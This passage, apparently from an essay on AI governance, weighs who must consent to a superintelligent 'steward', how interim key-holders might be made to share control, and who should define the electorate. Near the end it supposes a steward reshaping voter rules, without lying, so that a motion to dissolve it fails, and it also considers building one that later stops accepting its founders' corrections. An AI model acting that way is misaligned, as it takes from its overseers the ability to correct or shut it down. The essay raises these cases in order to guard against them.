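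An opinion poll can't show whether "the public" consents until someone decides which public to ask, which is Whelan's problem again. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, argues that AI companies are acting without the public's permission and would probably lose a vote. It cites a Glassdoor survey in which the share of American employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81 per cent in 2019 to 43 per cent. But the survey was about AI in general, not superintelligence, and Americans are only about 4 per cent of humanity. Pollsters have repeatedly found people in China and Indonesia much more favourable to AI than Americans are.

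Even a perfect world poll couldn't establish consent in the ordinary sense, which each person gives for herself. A patient consents to her own surgery, and the other patients on the ward can't vote to consent for her. By that standard, one refusal among eight billion people would stop the project, and about two billion children couldn't give valid consent at all.

A majority vote sets a lower bar because it can overrule the people who lose. Suppose a superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. (Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could do so within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News.) If 60 per cent of people voted to build it, they would expose the other 3.2 billion to a one-in-ten chance of death against their will. Democracies impose risks on dissenters when they build power stations, for example, but no power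 station puts everyone's life at risk. If Valentini is right that a majority can't vote a minority into slavery, it is hard to see how it could risk their lives on this scale.

However, refusing also harms people. About 60 million people die each year, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might save many of them. A rule that lets one person block it gives that person great power over the sick. Extinction is permanent and a delay need not be, so the best standard is probably demanding but short of unanimity. It might require strong evidence of safety before any vote, and then a large majority in every region of the world. Such a vote could authorise the project, but calling it humanity's consent would be misleading.

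Voters would also need to know who would have the power to correct the steward. A Kenyan might accept a steward that her government could help correct but reject one that only the US government could correct. The charter and the list of those who would hold this power should therefore be on the same ballot, and people should vote before anyone switches the steward on, while a refusal can still change something.

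### What would make the first holders give way

Forethought would settle the permanent terms later, because designing a world government for the period after AGI is very hard and people would do it better with more thought and help from AGI. This is reasonable if the interim key-holders will give up their advantage when that time comes.

Intelsat, which Forethought uses as its model, is an encouraging precedent because the leading power gave up some control. The interim agreement of 1964 gave the American company Comsat 61 per cent of the shares and aimed for permanent terms by 1970. The permanent terms took effect only in 1973, but they capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. However, the leading power needed the other members, because an international telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at each end, whereas the founders of an AGI project might need nobody else once they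 had built it.

AI developers' promises are a less encouraging precedent. Truthdig reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the company was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, but OpenAI never created the board.

The founders could also delay their deadline, which is five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever is sooner. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a committee of experts would, if necessary, decide when AGI had arrived. AGI has to do almost every job more cheaply than people can, so a system could be running much of the world and still not count if people could do jobs such as plumbing for less. If such a system became powerful in 2030 but the committee didn't recognise it as AGI until 2038, the founders would have until 2043.

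Forethought's draft names no fallback if the deadline passes without agreement. If the interim terms continue, the founders have little reason to concede anything. If the AI has to stop, the people who depend on it suffer most, so the founders could use the deadline to pressure outsiders. A better fallback would transfer the votes automatically, for example to the double majority of states and population. The United States would then go from 52 per cent of the votes to about 4 per cent of the population count and one state in 193, which should make it eager to agree on something else before the deadline.

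Somebody would still have to enforce the transfer against governments that controlled the data centres. Engineers could build the transfer into the steward's goals, as Goertzel proposed with his limit of 200 years, so that after a set date the steward would no longer accept corrections from the founders alone. This might work better than a treaty, but it means building a system that will one day disobey the people who run it, and a mistake in the rule could leave nobody able to correct the steward.

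### Constitutions that a few people wrote

Landemore replies to critics of a narrow start that later generations can widen it, as they did in many democracies. That widening was often slow, however. Goodin recounts in Bowman's volume that before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* predicted that the middle classes, once they had gained their own freedom, would help working people gain theirs. Most working men in the towns did not get the vote until 1867.

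In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites usually shared the vote because they feared revolution. They could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor knew that the elite could stop paying once the danger had passed. Giving the poor votes made the promise of continued payments believable. The same reasoning explains why a share in the steward's profits is worth less than a share in the keys that control it. It also implies that key-holders will share control only if they have something to fear.

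Excluded groups used to have several ways of frightening the people in charge, such as strikes, mass walkouts and armed revolt. In April 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike, and within a week parliament had voted to give every adult man a vote, though richer and better-educated men got up to three votes. According to Roman tradition, the common people walked out of the city in 494 BC and returned only when they had won their own officials, the tribunes, to protect them.

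These methods all work only if the rulers need the people they exclude or cannot defeat them. *The Silent Consensus* describes a future in which companies can do research, negotiate contracts and make goods almost entirely without human labour. It suggests that people could then lose their economic power and, increasingly, their political power. A strike would achieve very little in such an economy. A revolt might achieve even less if, as Forethought thinks possible, a project with superintelligence could disarm every other military power without bloodshed. A country that seceded would mainly deprive itself of the steward's services.

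Voting rights can expand for reasons other than fear. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that many members of Britain's elite gained from reform, because politicians with a larger electorate had to offer public services such as clean water instead of favours to a few. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a large petition, without any threat of revolution. Rivalry among key-holders could also lead them to admit others. Japan and Germany, for example, might support admitting Brazil and Kenya if they wanted allies against an American majority. Most individuals are far too weak to defend themselves against the rest of society, but laws protect them because nearly everyone benefits from such laws.

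These are reasons for some hope that inclusion will gradually widen again, but not for relying on it. The petitioners in New Zealand lived among the men who had to answer them, and rivals can also agree to keep everyone else out. Gradual inclusion seems least reliable when the people who first hold power are united and don't need anyone else's work.

So outsiders would do best to bargain before AGI arrives. Forethought lists threats other countries could make to get the United States to share control, such as closing their markets to American AI or forbidding their citizens to work on it. It has the founders mainly in mind, but India could make these threats too, since it has a huge market and many AI engineers. Leverage doesn't guarantee a place, however. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

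### Letting the steward draw up the list

If people can't agree on the demos, they might ask the steward to propose one. It could study every argument and work out how each rule would affect every village. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an approach that could support this, called coherent extrapolated volition. Under this approach, an AI would look for what people would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. Where deep moral disagreement remained, it would look for shared principles for handling it.

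But the AI needs to know whose wishes to extrapolate before it can begin. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends all living humans. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that this is the obvious default on which people who disagree about much else could settle, not that it is ideal. Adopting it ends the regress by convention, just as drivers can settle on one side of the road without first proving that it is the better side. It also means that people, not the AI, have made the most important choice about the demos.

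The steward's conflict of interest is serious because it would be choosing who may dismiss it. Suppose it can predict how everyone will vote, and 50.5 per cent of adults want to dissolve it. It might find that adding 16- and 17-year-olds, or excluding people who live in exempt countries, would bring this below half. As with measuring stakes, it wouldn't have to lie to justify either rule, because both have respectable arguments behind them. Politicians who draw their own constituency boundaries face the same temptation, but they can't predict votes nearly as well.

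Even an honest steward would have trouble showing that it hadn't done this. Rousseau thought that whoever drafts a people's laws should have no power to rule that people, and noted that many Greek cities had foreigners write their laws. Similarly, before the steward exists, people could ask several AI systems from different developers to propose a demos, provided none of those systems would ever govern. Once the steward exists, it could calculate how many people each proposed rule would leave out, as long as others could check the figures. But it should have no part in choosing the rule, and nobody should be able to change the rule after a motion to dissolve the steward has begun.
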